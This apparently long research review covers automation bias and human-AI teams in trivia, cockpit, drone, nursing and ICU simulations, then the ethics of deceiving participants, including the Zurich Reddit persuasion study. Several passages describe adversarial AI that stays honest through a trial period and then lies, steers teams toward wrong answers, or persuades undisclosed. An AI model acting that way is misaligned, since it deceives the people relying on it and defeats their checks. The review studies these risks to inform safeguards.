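A trial period works well against an AI that keeps lying at the same rate. An AI with 75% accuracy is more than 100 times as likely as one with 31% accuracy to get exactly eight out of ten test questions right. But an adaptive adversary can tell the truth until the trial ends. In the first ten rounds of the trivia game, the assistant was right as often as an honest AI with the same ability would have been, so its accuracy could not have warned the players. The team would need other evidence, such as an inspection of the software or an explanation of how the attacker got in.

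How strong that evidence must be depends on how well the team does without the AI. Let $g$ be the AI's accuracy if the repair worked, $b$ its accuracy if it didn't, and $h$ the humans' accuracy. If wrong answers are equally costly whoever gives them, giving the AI some of the team's points raises the expected score when the probability that the repair worked is above

$$\frac{h-b}{g-b}$$

With trivia players who are right 45% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time if repaired and 31% if not, the team should take the AI back if there is more than a 32% chance that the repair worked. The players are wrong so often that this can be the better choice even if the repair probably failed. If they were right 70% of the time, the threshold would be 89%.

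## Trained crews and clinicians in simulated work

Trained people ought to depend on an AI less than the trivia players did, because a pilot or nurse knows what normal readings look like, has a defined job, and often works beside a colleague who can catch mistakes. Researchers have tested these protections by staging faults in simulated cockpits, drone missions and hospital wards. But most of the "crews" were students who had just learned the task, and most of the clinicians decided alone, so there is less evidence about trained teams than the realistic settings suggest.

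### A second person in the cockpit

Skitka's experiments for NASA date from the 1990s, when the automated aid was a panel of short messages on a desktop computer. She first measured what the aid did to people working alone. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, half of them with a monitor that announced events and half without it. Skitka reports separate scores for ordinary events, for events the monitor failed to announce and for the whole session, and from these one can work out where the monitor helped and where it hurt:

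| Correct responses | With the monitor | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 events the monitor missed | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 false directives | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The students without a monitor received no false directives, and the totals imply that Skitka counted those six events as correct for them. The monitor therefore improved the overall score, but it also caused about six errors, which could outweigh the eleven it prevented if they were serious enough.

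The students underestimated the monitor, thinking that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still missed many of the events it failed to announce. Their sense of responsibility better predicted their errors, as those who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility followed more of its false directives (*r* = 0.66). A co-pilot might make this worse by adding one more person to leave the checking to.

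In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students flying a simulator alone with 96 flying in two-person crews. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. Over four flights, the automated monitor missed six events and gave six false directives. On average, people missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the false directives, and crews did no better than people alone.

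An independent second checker should have greatly reduced the number of missed events. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses each one about 31% of the time. Two such people watching independently would both miss the same event about 9.5% of the time, or 0.57 of six events. The expected improvement of 1.28 events is about three and a half times the standard error of the comparison, so the experiment would very probably have detected it. It could easily have failed to detect a smaller benefit, such as a co-pilot who prevented a quarter of the omissions.

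The error counts don't explain why the co-pilots helped so little. The multiplication task may have kept them from looking at the gauges, or each member may have assumed that the other was watching. Gauges also stayed in the red for only ten seconds, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot quickly. Giving co-pilots their own button and no other work would be a fairer test of how much a second observer can help.

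### Telling people to verify

The same experiment compared three kinds of instructions. Some participants learned that they could check the monitor's directives against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. The rest also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid these errors.

| Instructions | False directives followed, out of six |
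|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus training about the errors | 2.59 |

Skitka concludes that training about the errors worked and that the order to verify did not, but her evidence for the training is weaker than the reported *F*(2,72) = 12.80 suggests. If the three groups were the same size, her averages and standard deviations imply an *F* of about 3.8, with a *p* value of about 0.03. The printed figure may be a mistake, because it is close to the result of not dividing by the variation within groups. By the same calculation, the trained group clearly did better than the group for which verifying was optional, but its advantage over the group that had to verify could be due to chance.

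Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, but this made no difference. The word appeared with true and false directives alike, so it didn't indicate which ones to check, and participants could learn to ignore it.

None of the instructions reduced omissions. This makes sense, because a false directive gives a trained person something to check at a particular moment. When the monitor stays silent, she has to keep checking the gauges unprompted, which is the work the monitor was supposed to take over.

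Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only afterwards, by comparing pilots who already differed, and careful pilots may feel more accountable.

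The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any procedure in which one crew member asks another whether she checked, because she may sincerely but wrongly say yes. A companion NASA experiment found that two-pilot crews still made omission and commission errors, but it didn't test pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

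### When the failing teammate is the pilot

The cockpit monitor only issued messages, but in a series of experiments at Arizona State University, the machine was supposedly a member of the crew. Three teammates flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground, communicating by text chat. The navigator sent the route, the pilot set the altitude and speed, and the photographer asked the pilot for changes and told the others when a picture was good, so nobody could do the job alone. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises three of the experiments, all with students paid $10 an hour.

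In the first study, the pilot was an ordinary human participant in all twenty teams, but the researchers told the other two members of ten teams that the pilot was a synthetic agent. Those teams liked their pilot more, but they planned less and were less efficient at getting good photographs. Only the label was meant to differ between the two groups, a comparison that the spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues lacked. However, members of the other ten teams had seen one another before the task, while those told that the pilot was synthetic never saw the pilot, so the label may not fully explain why they planned less and were less efficient.

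In the second experiment, the pilot was real software in ten teams, a student in ten others, and an experimenter in the last ten, who followed a script for asking teammates for information at the right moments. According to *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, the teams with the experimenter overcame more unexpected problems than the teams with the software, which did about as well as those with a student pilot. One member who coordinates well can therefore help the whole team, though the experimenter was also more practised than anyone else.

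In the third experiment, the researchers planted the failures. Twenty teams of two students worked with a hidden experimenter who played a synthetic pilot with a limited vocabulary. They flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions at least a week apart. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* explains that each failure came at a chosen target and the team had limited time to solve it.

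| Failure | How the researchers staged it | How teams did |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | The pilot's or photographer's display lost information or showed errors | Overcame more as the missions went on |
| Autonomy failure | The pilot misunderstood, acted wrongly or gave false information | Overcame fewer as the missions went on |
| Hijack | The pilot flew to a site known to be a threat and claimed otherwise | Did poorly |

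Experience seems to have helped teams deal with a broken display but not with errors by the AI pilot. Teams may have come to rely on the AI pilot as they got used to it, or the later autonomy failures may have been harder. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving different teams the same failures in a different order.

The hijack is the closest of the three to an AI that lies and also the hardest to interpret. It happened once, near the end of the last mission, when teams had 20 targets to photograph instead of the usual 11 to 13. They may have failed because they trusted the pilot or because they were too busy to check. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* doesn't report how many of the twenty teams overcame the hijack, and even an exact count would leave a lot of uncertainty. If six had succeeded, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate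 would run from about 12% to 54%.

### Which teams recovered

The Arizona State researchers looked for an explanation in the rhythm of the teams' messages. For each minute, they recorded whether each member had sent a message, then compared every minute with every other to find matches. When a whole sequence of minutes repeats, the matches form a diagonal line on the resulting chart. The *determinism* of a team's communication is

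$$\text{DET} = \frac{\text{matches on diagonal lines}}{\text{all matches}}$$

A team that repeated a pattern perfectly would score 100%. In the second experiment, teams with the software pilot were rigid, teams with a student pilot were erratic, and the more successful teams with an experimenter fell in between. The researchers argue that a moderate amount of stability helps a team adapt.

The paper's examples from the third experiment don't add much support. A team that overcame every failure, including the hijack, had a determinism of 48%, and a team that did poorly had 54%. The paper describes the successful team as more rigid, although by its own definition the lower figure means less rigid. A six-point difference between two teams is weak evidence in any case. Silence also counts as a repeated pattern, so high determinism can mean that a team has a fixed routine or that nobody is writing.

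The two teams' messages are easier to interpret. Members of the successful team sent more messages during every failure, while the other team's navigator sent none during the autonomy failure. But people who notice a problem naturally write more, so spotting the failures may have led to the extra messages rather than the reverse. The same doubt applies to *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, in which Grimm, Gorman and colleagues correlated the way teams adapted to failures with the teams' performance in two such experiments.

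Researchers can test what training causes because they decide who receives it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues gave 30 teams either coordination training, training in how much to trust the agent, or control training. A hidden person again played the agent in each team. Teams with coordination training offered more information relative to what they requested, photographed targets faster and overcame more autonomy failures. In a related paper, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming*, the group writes that how much training affects what teams say needs further study.

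This is the most encouraging result for defined roles, and it suggests why an order to verify may be weaker. A crew member told to verify still has to remember to look, whereas one who routinely sends her own information gives her teammates something to compare with the agent's claim. A researcher could test this explanation by having teams share information unrelated to the agent's errors and seeing whether they still catch more of those errors.

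### Nurses with misleading predictions

In medicine, most researchers have tested one clinician at a time. One of the largest of these studies appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and its researchers describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

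Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The drop can exceed 100% because the score seems to measure how much more concern people showed for emergency patients than for the others. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. A fall of 100% would close the gap, and a fall of 120% would mean they worried slightly more about the patients who were safe.

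At the midpoint of each range, good predictions helped by 60% and bad ones hurt by 108%. If every prediction were at one of these two extremes, about 64% would have to be good for the AI to break even on average. A hospital would presumably want a much higher figure, since missing an emergency does more harm than making an unnecessary bedside visit.

The AI did badly on some cases that participants handled easily without it. When participants saw its predictions for these cases, they repeated its mistakes instead of correcting them. Adding the notes to the prediction didn't significantly change the results. The researchers say that experience doesn't reliably predict who can recover from an AI's mistakes, but the study included only a dozen licensed nurses, which is hardly enough to settle the question.

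### Physicians with unsafe advice

Intensive-care physicians did much better in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each examined six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ward had a working monitor, a paper chart, a mannequin and a nurse, always played by the same experimenter. For each patient, the physicians prescribed a dose of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommendation, and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

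The researchers wrote all six recommendations. Two were unsafe because the dose of one or both treatments was far too high or too low. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.5 and a slight general tendency to refuse advice. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation.

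This success may be partly due to how extreme the errors were. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports that doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so the bad doses were fairly easy to recognise. The physicians had also committed to their own dose before seeing the AI's. A real system's errors might be closer to a plausible dose, and a busy physician might look at the recommendation first.

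A recommendation can influence physicians even when they stop it. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of all trials. They moved their doses of the blood-pressure drug by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, because the unsafe doses were further from their first prescriptions. A physician could therefore reject an unsafe dose and still prescribe a worse one than her first.

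Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed 37% more looks at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe. But they didn't look more often at the AI's explanations, the chart or the patient. This wasn't necessarily careless, because they had already examined the chart and the patient. But it suggests that they recognised bad advice by comparing it with what they already believed, which would not help a physician whose first judgement was also wrong. Festor and colleagues note that in earlier studies of medical imaging, explanations didn't help physicians identify biased models either.

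### The colleague at the bedside

The Imperial simulation tested individual physicians, but it also included a small test of whether a colleague could sway them. In one of the two unsafe cases, after the physician had decided whether to stop the AI, a nurse following a script tried three times to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had decided to stop the unsafe dose, but the nurse persuaded them to accept it.

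So a colleague can reintroduce a wrong cue after someone has caught it, as happened to the suspicious member of Team 18 in the puzzle experiment. The 5% rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 18%. A real nurse whom the physician knew and respected might be more persuasive than a stranger with a script.

The nurse seems to have argued against whichever decision the physician had made. If so, about six physicians who had accepted the unsafe advice heard a colleague object, and none changed their minds. This is discouraging for the use of a second checker as a safeguard, but six people are far too few to show how often an objection works. Its success would also depend on whether it mentioned the right facts.

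The other safeguard was asking a senior colleague for a second opinion. Physicians did so in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Those whose doses had moved most towards the unsafe advice tended to ask, so the requests were partly directed at the cases that needed them. But physicians failed to stop 13 unsafe recommendations. They asked for help with seven of these, about the same share as for unsafe advice in general, and the other six would have gone through without a second opinion.

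Nobody provided the senior opinions, so the experiment can't show which errors seniors would have caught. Senior physicians in the study themselves failed to stop 17% of the unsafe advice. A junior who presents the AI's dose as her own plan could also make the error harder for the senior to notice.

Even a fully independent second physician would have a cost, because she would also stop some good advice. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, that each physician stops 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe advice, and that either of two physicians can veto a recommendation:

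| Out of 1,000 recommendations | One physician | Two independent physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice that goes through | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Safe advice that someone stops | 276 | 471 |

The second physician prevents about seven unsafe treatments but blocks almost 200 safe ones. This may be a good trade-off if stopping the AI only means using the physician's own dose, which is probably also safe, but it is a worse trade-off if the AI's advice is better than what the physicians would have chosen.

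### What simulation adds and removes

Realistic equipment doesn't make the errors realistic. Each of these experiments packed far more failures into a session than a working system would be likely to produce:

| Experiment | Who decided | Planted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, crew experiment | 48 students alone and 48 student pairs | 12 in four short flights |
| *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams*, third experiment | 20 student pairs with a hidden experimenter | Some in nine of ten missions, plus one hijack |
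| Festor and colleagues | 38 physicians, each alone | Two in six patients |

People who come to a simulation to test an AI probably expect something to go wrong, so they should be more alert than on an ordinary shift. The Imperial physicians also had no time pressure and no other patients. But nobody can be harmed in a simulation, so people may take risks they would avoid at work. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the 83% could be too high or too low as an estimate for a real ward.

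The results agree with those from students on several points. Specific training about the errors seems to have helped in the cockpit, as specific information about an AI's weaknesses has elsewhere, and a low opinion of the monitor was not enough to protect people. The nursing results also resemble those from the puzzle and film experiments, which is less surprising because nearly all the nursing participants were students too.

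The physicians are the exception, letting 17% of the unsafe advice through, whereas people who consulted a wrong chatbot about a puzzle followed it about 80% of the time. Expertise probably explains part of the difference, but the physicians also gave their own answer first, and the unsafe doses were probably easier to recognise than the puzzles' tempting wrong answers. Testing physicians on both extreme and subtle errors would show how much of their resistance was due to the errors being easy to recognise.

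Studies also conflict on whether a second person helps. Skitka's co-pilots made no measurable difference, but in Zercher and colleagues' hiring teams, a person who initially favored the right candidate usually persuaded the others. The hiring teams only had to discuss one decision, so the busier co-pilots may have lacked time rather than influence.

A direct test in medicine would need pairs of real clinicians. In one condition, the second physician would see the AI's advice and the first physician's decision before making her own. In the other, she would examine the patient and record her own dose before seeing either. If seeing both first kept her from catching anything the first physician missed, 17% of unsafe advice would still get through, compared with about 3% if she were fully independent. With one unsafe recommendation per pair, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require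 about 70 pairs in each condition. That is about 280 physicians, more than seven times as many as Festor and colleagues recruited.

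## The ethics of deceiving participants

The trial of paired physicians would give unsafe advice to about 280 doctors who had agreed to take part without knowing which advice was unsafe. No real patient could be harmed, but the doctors would make mistakes that the researchers had set up, sometimes in front of a colleague. Professional bodies and governments allow this kind of research under certain conditions.

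### What the rules require

Many American psychologists follow the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA). Under Standard 8.07, they may deceive participants only if the study has "significant prospective scientific, educational, or applied value" and no effective nondeceptive alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

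These conditions have changed little in forty years. Athabasca University's *Principle E* quotes the APA's 1982 version, which covered the study's value, alternatives to deception and a prompt explanation to participants. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, a journal article on the 1992 version, calls the APA's principles a notable exception because few others had examined when deception is acceptable. According to the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the APA is revising the code again and has scheduled a session on the current draft for August 2026.

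The Common Rule is the US regulation for human research that federal agencies conduct or support. An institutional review board (IRB) of at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, decides whether a study meets it. Under section 46.116(f), the board can let researchers leave out or alter parts of the consent information. The main conditions are that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that researchers couldn't practicably do it without the change, and that the change doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Whenever appropriate, researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards.

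Some studies can avoid full review. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, exempt "benign behavioral interventions" with adults if they are brief, harmless and painless, among other conditions. Playing an online game is one of the listed examples, so a trivia experiment could qualify. But if researchers deceive participants about the study's nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed in advance to be kept unaware of them or misled about them.

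HHS (2017), the US health department, published an advisory committee's interpretation of these conditions. The whole intervention should take no more than a few hours on a single day, which would exclude the drone missions at Arizona State that ran over two sessions. Researchers also can't attach sensors to the body, so a study like the EEG experiment by Baker and colleagues, which took place in Britain, would need review under the US rules even if the participants had agreed to be misled.

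Participants' advance agreement to deception isn't always enough for a study to qualify for the exemption. In one of the committee's examples, students try a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team rejects them all. They know that the researchers are withholding some of the aims and methods, but the committee refuses the exemption because many would feel shame or humiliation, including when they learn the truth. It accepts a study in which restaurant customers don't know that the researchers are varying the suggested tip. An AI that gives a wrong trivia answer seems closer to the tip study, while one that gives harmful advice about a fight with a friend may be closer to the dating app study.

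The guidance is less clear about whether a planted error counts as deception. The committee also exempts a study that times students on a word puzzle with no solution, without mentioning any agreement to be misled. By that standard, a researcher who truthfully warns participants that the AI can be wrong might not need such an agreement, but one who describes a hostile AI as a helpful teammate would.

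Canada's rules are similar. According to a Lumen Learning textbook on research methods, both the APA code and the Tri-Council Policy Statement, Canada's national policy on research with people, cover consent, deception and debriefing. Article 3.7 of the Canadian policy allows altered consent if the risk is minimal, participants' welfare is unlikely to suffer, and asking for full consent first would make it impossible or impracticable to answer the research question properly. Researchers must define exactly what they are altering, debrief participants whenever possible and appropriate, and let them withdraw their data where possible.

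The APA standard and both countries' provisions on altered consent share three criteria: whether there is an adequate alternative, whether the risk is limited, and whether participants will learn the truth afterwards. The APA's absolute ban starts at severe distress, while the altered-consent provisions require minimal risk. The APA also sets a deadline for explaining the deception, whereas the Common Rule leaves the timing to the board. The US exemption is looser. It relies on participants' agreement to be misled, and researchers don't have to show that they had no alternative or to debrief anyone, although the advisory committee tells them to consider debriefing.

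### Whether the evidence justifies the deception

The case for deceiving participants is that someone who knows which outputs are wrong can't show whether she would have caught them. Asking people to predict their own behaviour is a poor substitute, because in the study by Sabour and colleagues, most people with steered advisers called them helpful. Researchers could instead wait for a deployed AI to fail, but then real patients or customers would be harmed.

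This argument justifies hiding *which* outputs are wrong, but not necessarily hiding that the researcher planted errors, that the AI is working against the team, or that a person is playing the AI. Researchers should have to justify each of these separately.

The most basic objection concerns autonomy. As Athabasca University notes, people might have refused to take part if they had known the truth. It helps if participants agree in advance to be misled, because they then know that something is hidden, but they still can't judge whether they would object to it. A researcher could describe the full design to a separate group of similar people and ask whether they would take part. If many refused, she would have good reason to change the design.

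Experimental economists mostly reject deception for a different reason. Their experiments work only if people believe the stated rules, and laboratories often recruit from the same pool of students, so one researcher's lie can spoil another's data. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested this in 2008 by deceiving some participants and inviting everyone back for a later experiment. The deceived and undeceived groups differed significantly in who returned and, to a lesser extent, in how they behaved. This offers some support for banning deception, but not for the view that a single deception ruins a laboratory. Economists also tend to object more to false statements than to omissions, so many would probably accept planted errors with an honest warning but not an invented AI.

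The last objection is that debriefing may not work. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard told people that they were good or bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores were made up. People given high scores still rated their ability more highly than those given low ones. Debriefing worked much better when the researchers also explained how false impressions persist. This matters for experiments like the one by Jones and colleagues, in which the assistant could invent facts to support a wrong answer. Telling participants only that some answers were wrong would leave them to work out which facts were invented.

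### How much each design hides

The designs in this literature can be ordered roughly by how much they conceal:

| Design | Example | What participants don't know | What the researcher can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the AI may err | Drone surveillance | Which cues are wrong | How people behave without a warning |
| Questions that a real model gets wrong | Film details | That the questions were chosen to make it fail | How often people go wrong in ordinary use |
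| Random lean between defensible options | Practitioners' decisions | That chance decided what the AI favoured | Whether people catch an error |
| Hidden adversarial aim | Trivia game | That the AI is working against them | How a forewarned team would defend itself |
| Invented AI | "Alice" in the spacecraft task | That a person is playing the AI | How people respond to a real AI's mistakes |

A researcher can probably give a general warning without affecting the results much, since such warnings seem to have only weak effects on behaviour. She could go further and tell participants that she has planted some errors. This might make them more suspicious, but she could measure the effect by telling only half of the teams. If both halves followed the AI equally often, later researchers would have no reason to hide the planted errors.

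Researchers can use a real model's errors instead of inventing them, but choosing questions the model gets wrong can still give participants a false impression of it. This method also works only while the model keeps failing. Newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly, so a researcher repeating the study today would probably have to show saved answers from an older model and decide whether to disclose that. If the AI is instead randomly assigned an option to favour, it can give true reasons for a defensible choice. Participants are still mistaken about why it favours that option, and the researcher learns how far the AI sways them but not whether they would notice bad advice.

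Secrecy can also make results harder to interpret, as it did in the trivia experiment. Musaffar and colleagues warned the language models about malicious teammates but not the human players, so their comparison of the two is not quite fair. Running more human teams with the same warning would fix this and show whether the attack works without secrecy.

Having a hidden person pose as an AI is harder to justify than it used to be. When Kelley simulated his calendar in 1983, no program could have done what the hidden person did. Today, a researcher who needs a fluent conversation partner can give a live model secret instructions. This is still deceptive, but she doesn't have to lie about what participants are talking to. A hidden person may still be necessary to simulate an AI that doesn't exist yet, or for a task that needs very consistent behaviour. Even then, the researcher could tell participants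 that a person may control parts of the system.

More concealment doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The people who flew with Alice believed something false, but it is hard to see how this could have hurt them. Sabour and colleagues used real AI advisers, but these were meant to steer people towards bad choices about relationships and money. Recognising the risk, the researchers used hypothetical decisions, screened out people at risk and debriefed everyone.

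Published reports often make these protections hard to assess. Musaffar and colleagues state that an IRB approved their protocol but don't describe a debriefing, though the players may well have had one. The two drone papers also cite an ethics approval. But readers can't tell from an approval alone what participants believed or when they learned the truth, which matters for judging both the data and the ethics. Researchers could easily publish their consent and debriefing wording in an appendix.

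### What changes when participants are a team

Participants can normally leave whenever they like, but someone who leaves a three-person team may end the session for the other two. That person may stay so that the others don't lose their payment. Researchers can reduce this pressure by promising to pay everyone in full if anyone leaves.

Withdrawing data afterwards is more complicated. Researchers can delete one person's private answers and messages, but that person's influence on the team's decisions remains. Deleting the team's decisions as well respects the person's wishes more fully, but it also discards their teammates' work. If researchers do this and each person has an independent 5% chance of withdrawing, they can expect to lose 14% of three-person teams and about a third of eight-person teams. An experiment that needs 37 three-person teams per condition would therefore need to recruit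 about 43.

Withdrawals could also bias the result, because people who were fooled may be more embarrassed and so more likely to withdraw. Suppose 20 of 40 teams follow a wrong cue. If six of those 20 withdraw and two of the other 20 do, the measured follow rate falls from 50% to 44%. Researchers should report how many teams withdrew from each condition, which they can do without keeping those teams' answers.

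Members may also blame one another for an error the researcher planted. In the puzzle experiment, one member of Team 18 suspected the clues and another insisted on trusting them. If the debriefing revealed only that the clues were unhelpful, both would learn who had been right. This kind of embarrassment led the advisory committee to refuse the exemption for the dating study. The researcher should explain that she chose the errors to be convincing, and she shouldn't show teammates one another's private answers or scores.

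Deception experiments are riskier for real colleagues than for strangers. The US exemption depends partly on whether disclosing people's responses outside the research could damage their reputation or employability, and teammates who hear those responses can repeat them at work. The APA code also requires psychologists to protect students and subordinates from adverse consequences if they refuse to take part. Researchers who test a hospital team should therefore recruit without going through its managers and give the hospital only combined results. An employer who plants AI errors in ordinary work to see who catches them has a much weaker justification. The code allows some workplace research without consent, but only if it is unlikely to cause distress or harm and poses no risk to anyone's employability.

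Finally, the debriefing has to reach everyone, including people who left early. If an emailed debriefing has a 90% chance of reaching each person, all three members of a team will receive it only 73% of the time. Anyone who misses it may hear a garbled version from a teammate or nothing at all. Debriefing the team together before it leaves is more reliable, as long as each person can also speak to the researcher alone. If early participants might reveal the trick to later ones, researchers can ask them to keep it secret. The APA code also permits waiting until data collection ends, but in a long study, early participants would hold false beliefs for months.

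### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment without any of these protections. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They did not disclose that a language model had written the comments. Some were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first inferred the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from that person's earlier posts.

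The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers informed the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told users in April 2025. In one instruction, the researchers falsely told the language model that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers argued that a realistic test of AI persuasion required people who didn't know about it. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. A university ethics committee that reviewed the project in advance had called it exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

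The moderators objected that users had come to argue with other people, not to be test subjects. They also disputed that the deception was necessary, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a copy of the forum's posts, without intervening in live discussions. The university replied to their complaint by defending the project as important and low-risk, but said it had formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers later decided not to publish their results.

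The researchers had a point about realism. Participants who sign up for a persuasion experiment may be more guarded than people arguing online, and a copy of old posts can't show whether a new comment would change anyone's mind. But the lack of contact with users also weakened the evidence. The researchers couldn't confirm who the users were, whether they were all human, or whether those who credited a comment with changing their view had really changed it.

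The study did worse on the other tests. False testimony about rape or racism could cause real distress in a forum where nobody had screened for vulnerable readers. Debriefing couldn't reach everyone affected, because many people read a discussion without leaving a trace. The researchers could have run a better study by asking the moderators for permission and recruiting members who agreed that some of the comments they received over the next few months might come from undisclosed AIs. These members would have been a little more suspicious than ordinary users, but many would probably have stopped thinking about the possibility after a few weeks.

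### Publishing methods that mislead teams

Even if participants are not harmed, a published method could help someone mislead other teams. Musaffar and colleagues published the details of their attack. They argue that its limitations make it largely ineffective in the real world, and that publishing it will help others build safer assistants and understand how vulnerable teams are.

These reasons conflict, because if the attack wouldn't work outside a trivia game, the experiment is weaker evidence that real teams are vulnerable. The researchers also conclude that people could build such attackers with limited data, which seems less reassuring than their ethics statement. Both statements could be true, because the software depends on quick feedback, but its tactic of agreeing with the team's most accurate member when that member is wrong could work elsewhere.

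Publishing still seems reasonable here. The tactic takes one sentence to describe, and nobody can test a defence against it without knowing what it is. The attack uses a small network with three layers of 16 units, so keeping the code secret wouldn't have delayed a competent attacker for long. The case for publishing is weaker for instructions that reliably turn an ordinary chatbot into a persuasive liar, since anyone could copy them without technical skill. Researchers could describe such instructions in general terms and share the exact text only with people who explain why they need it.

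An IRB's approval doesn't settle whether a method is safe to publish. Under the Common Rule (eCFR), a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. Its job is to protect the participants. The decision about publication therefore falls to the researchers, their funders and the journal, who should ideally discuss it before the experiment begins.

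### A model consent statement and debriefing

For the experiment on three-person teams specified earlier, with four planted errors in forty questions, the consent form could include the following:

> You will answer questions in a team of three, and an AI may help you. The AI can be wrong. We will not explain everything about the AI or the purpose of the study until the end, and some of what you see may mislead you. You can stop at any time, and we will still pay everyone in your team in full. If any member later asks us to delete their data, we will delete the whole team's decisions and will not tell the others who asked.

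The researcher would then debrief the teams that had the misleading AI in person:

> We made the AI give wrong answers to four of your forty questions because we wanted to see whether discussion helps a team catch them. Here are those questions, with the AI's answers and the correct ones. Please read them carefully, because people often keep believing something after learning it is false. We chose wrong answers that many people find convincing, so nobody in your team is to blame for believing or defending one. The number of errors does not show how often AI is wrong in ordinary use. Each of you can now talk to us privately, and you have two weeks to ask us to delete your data.
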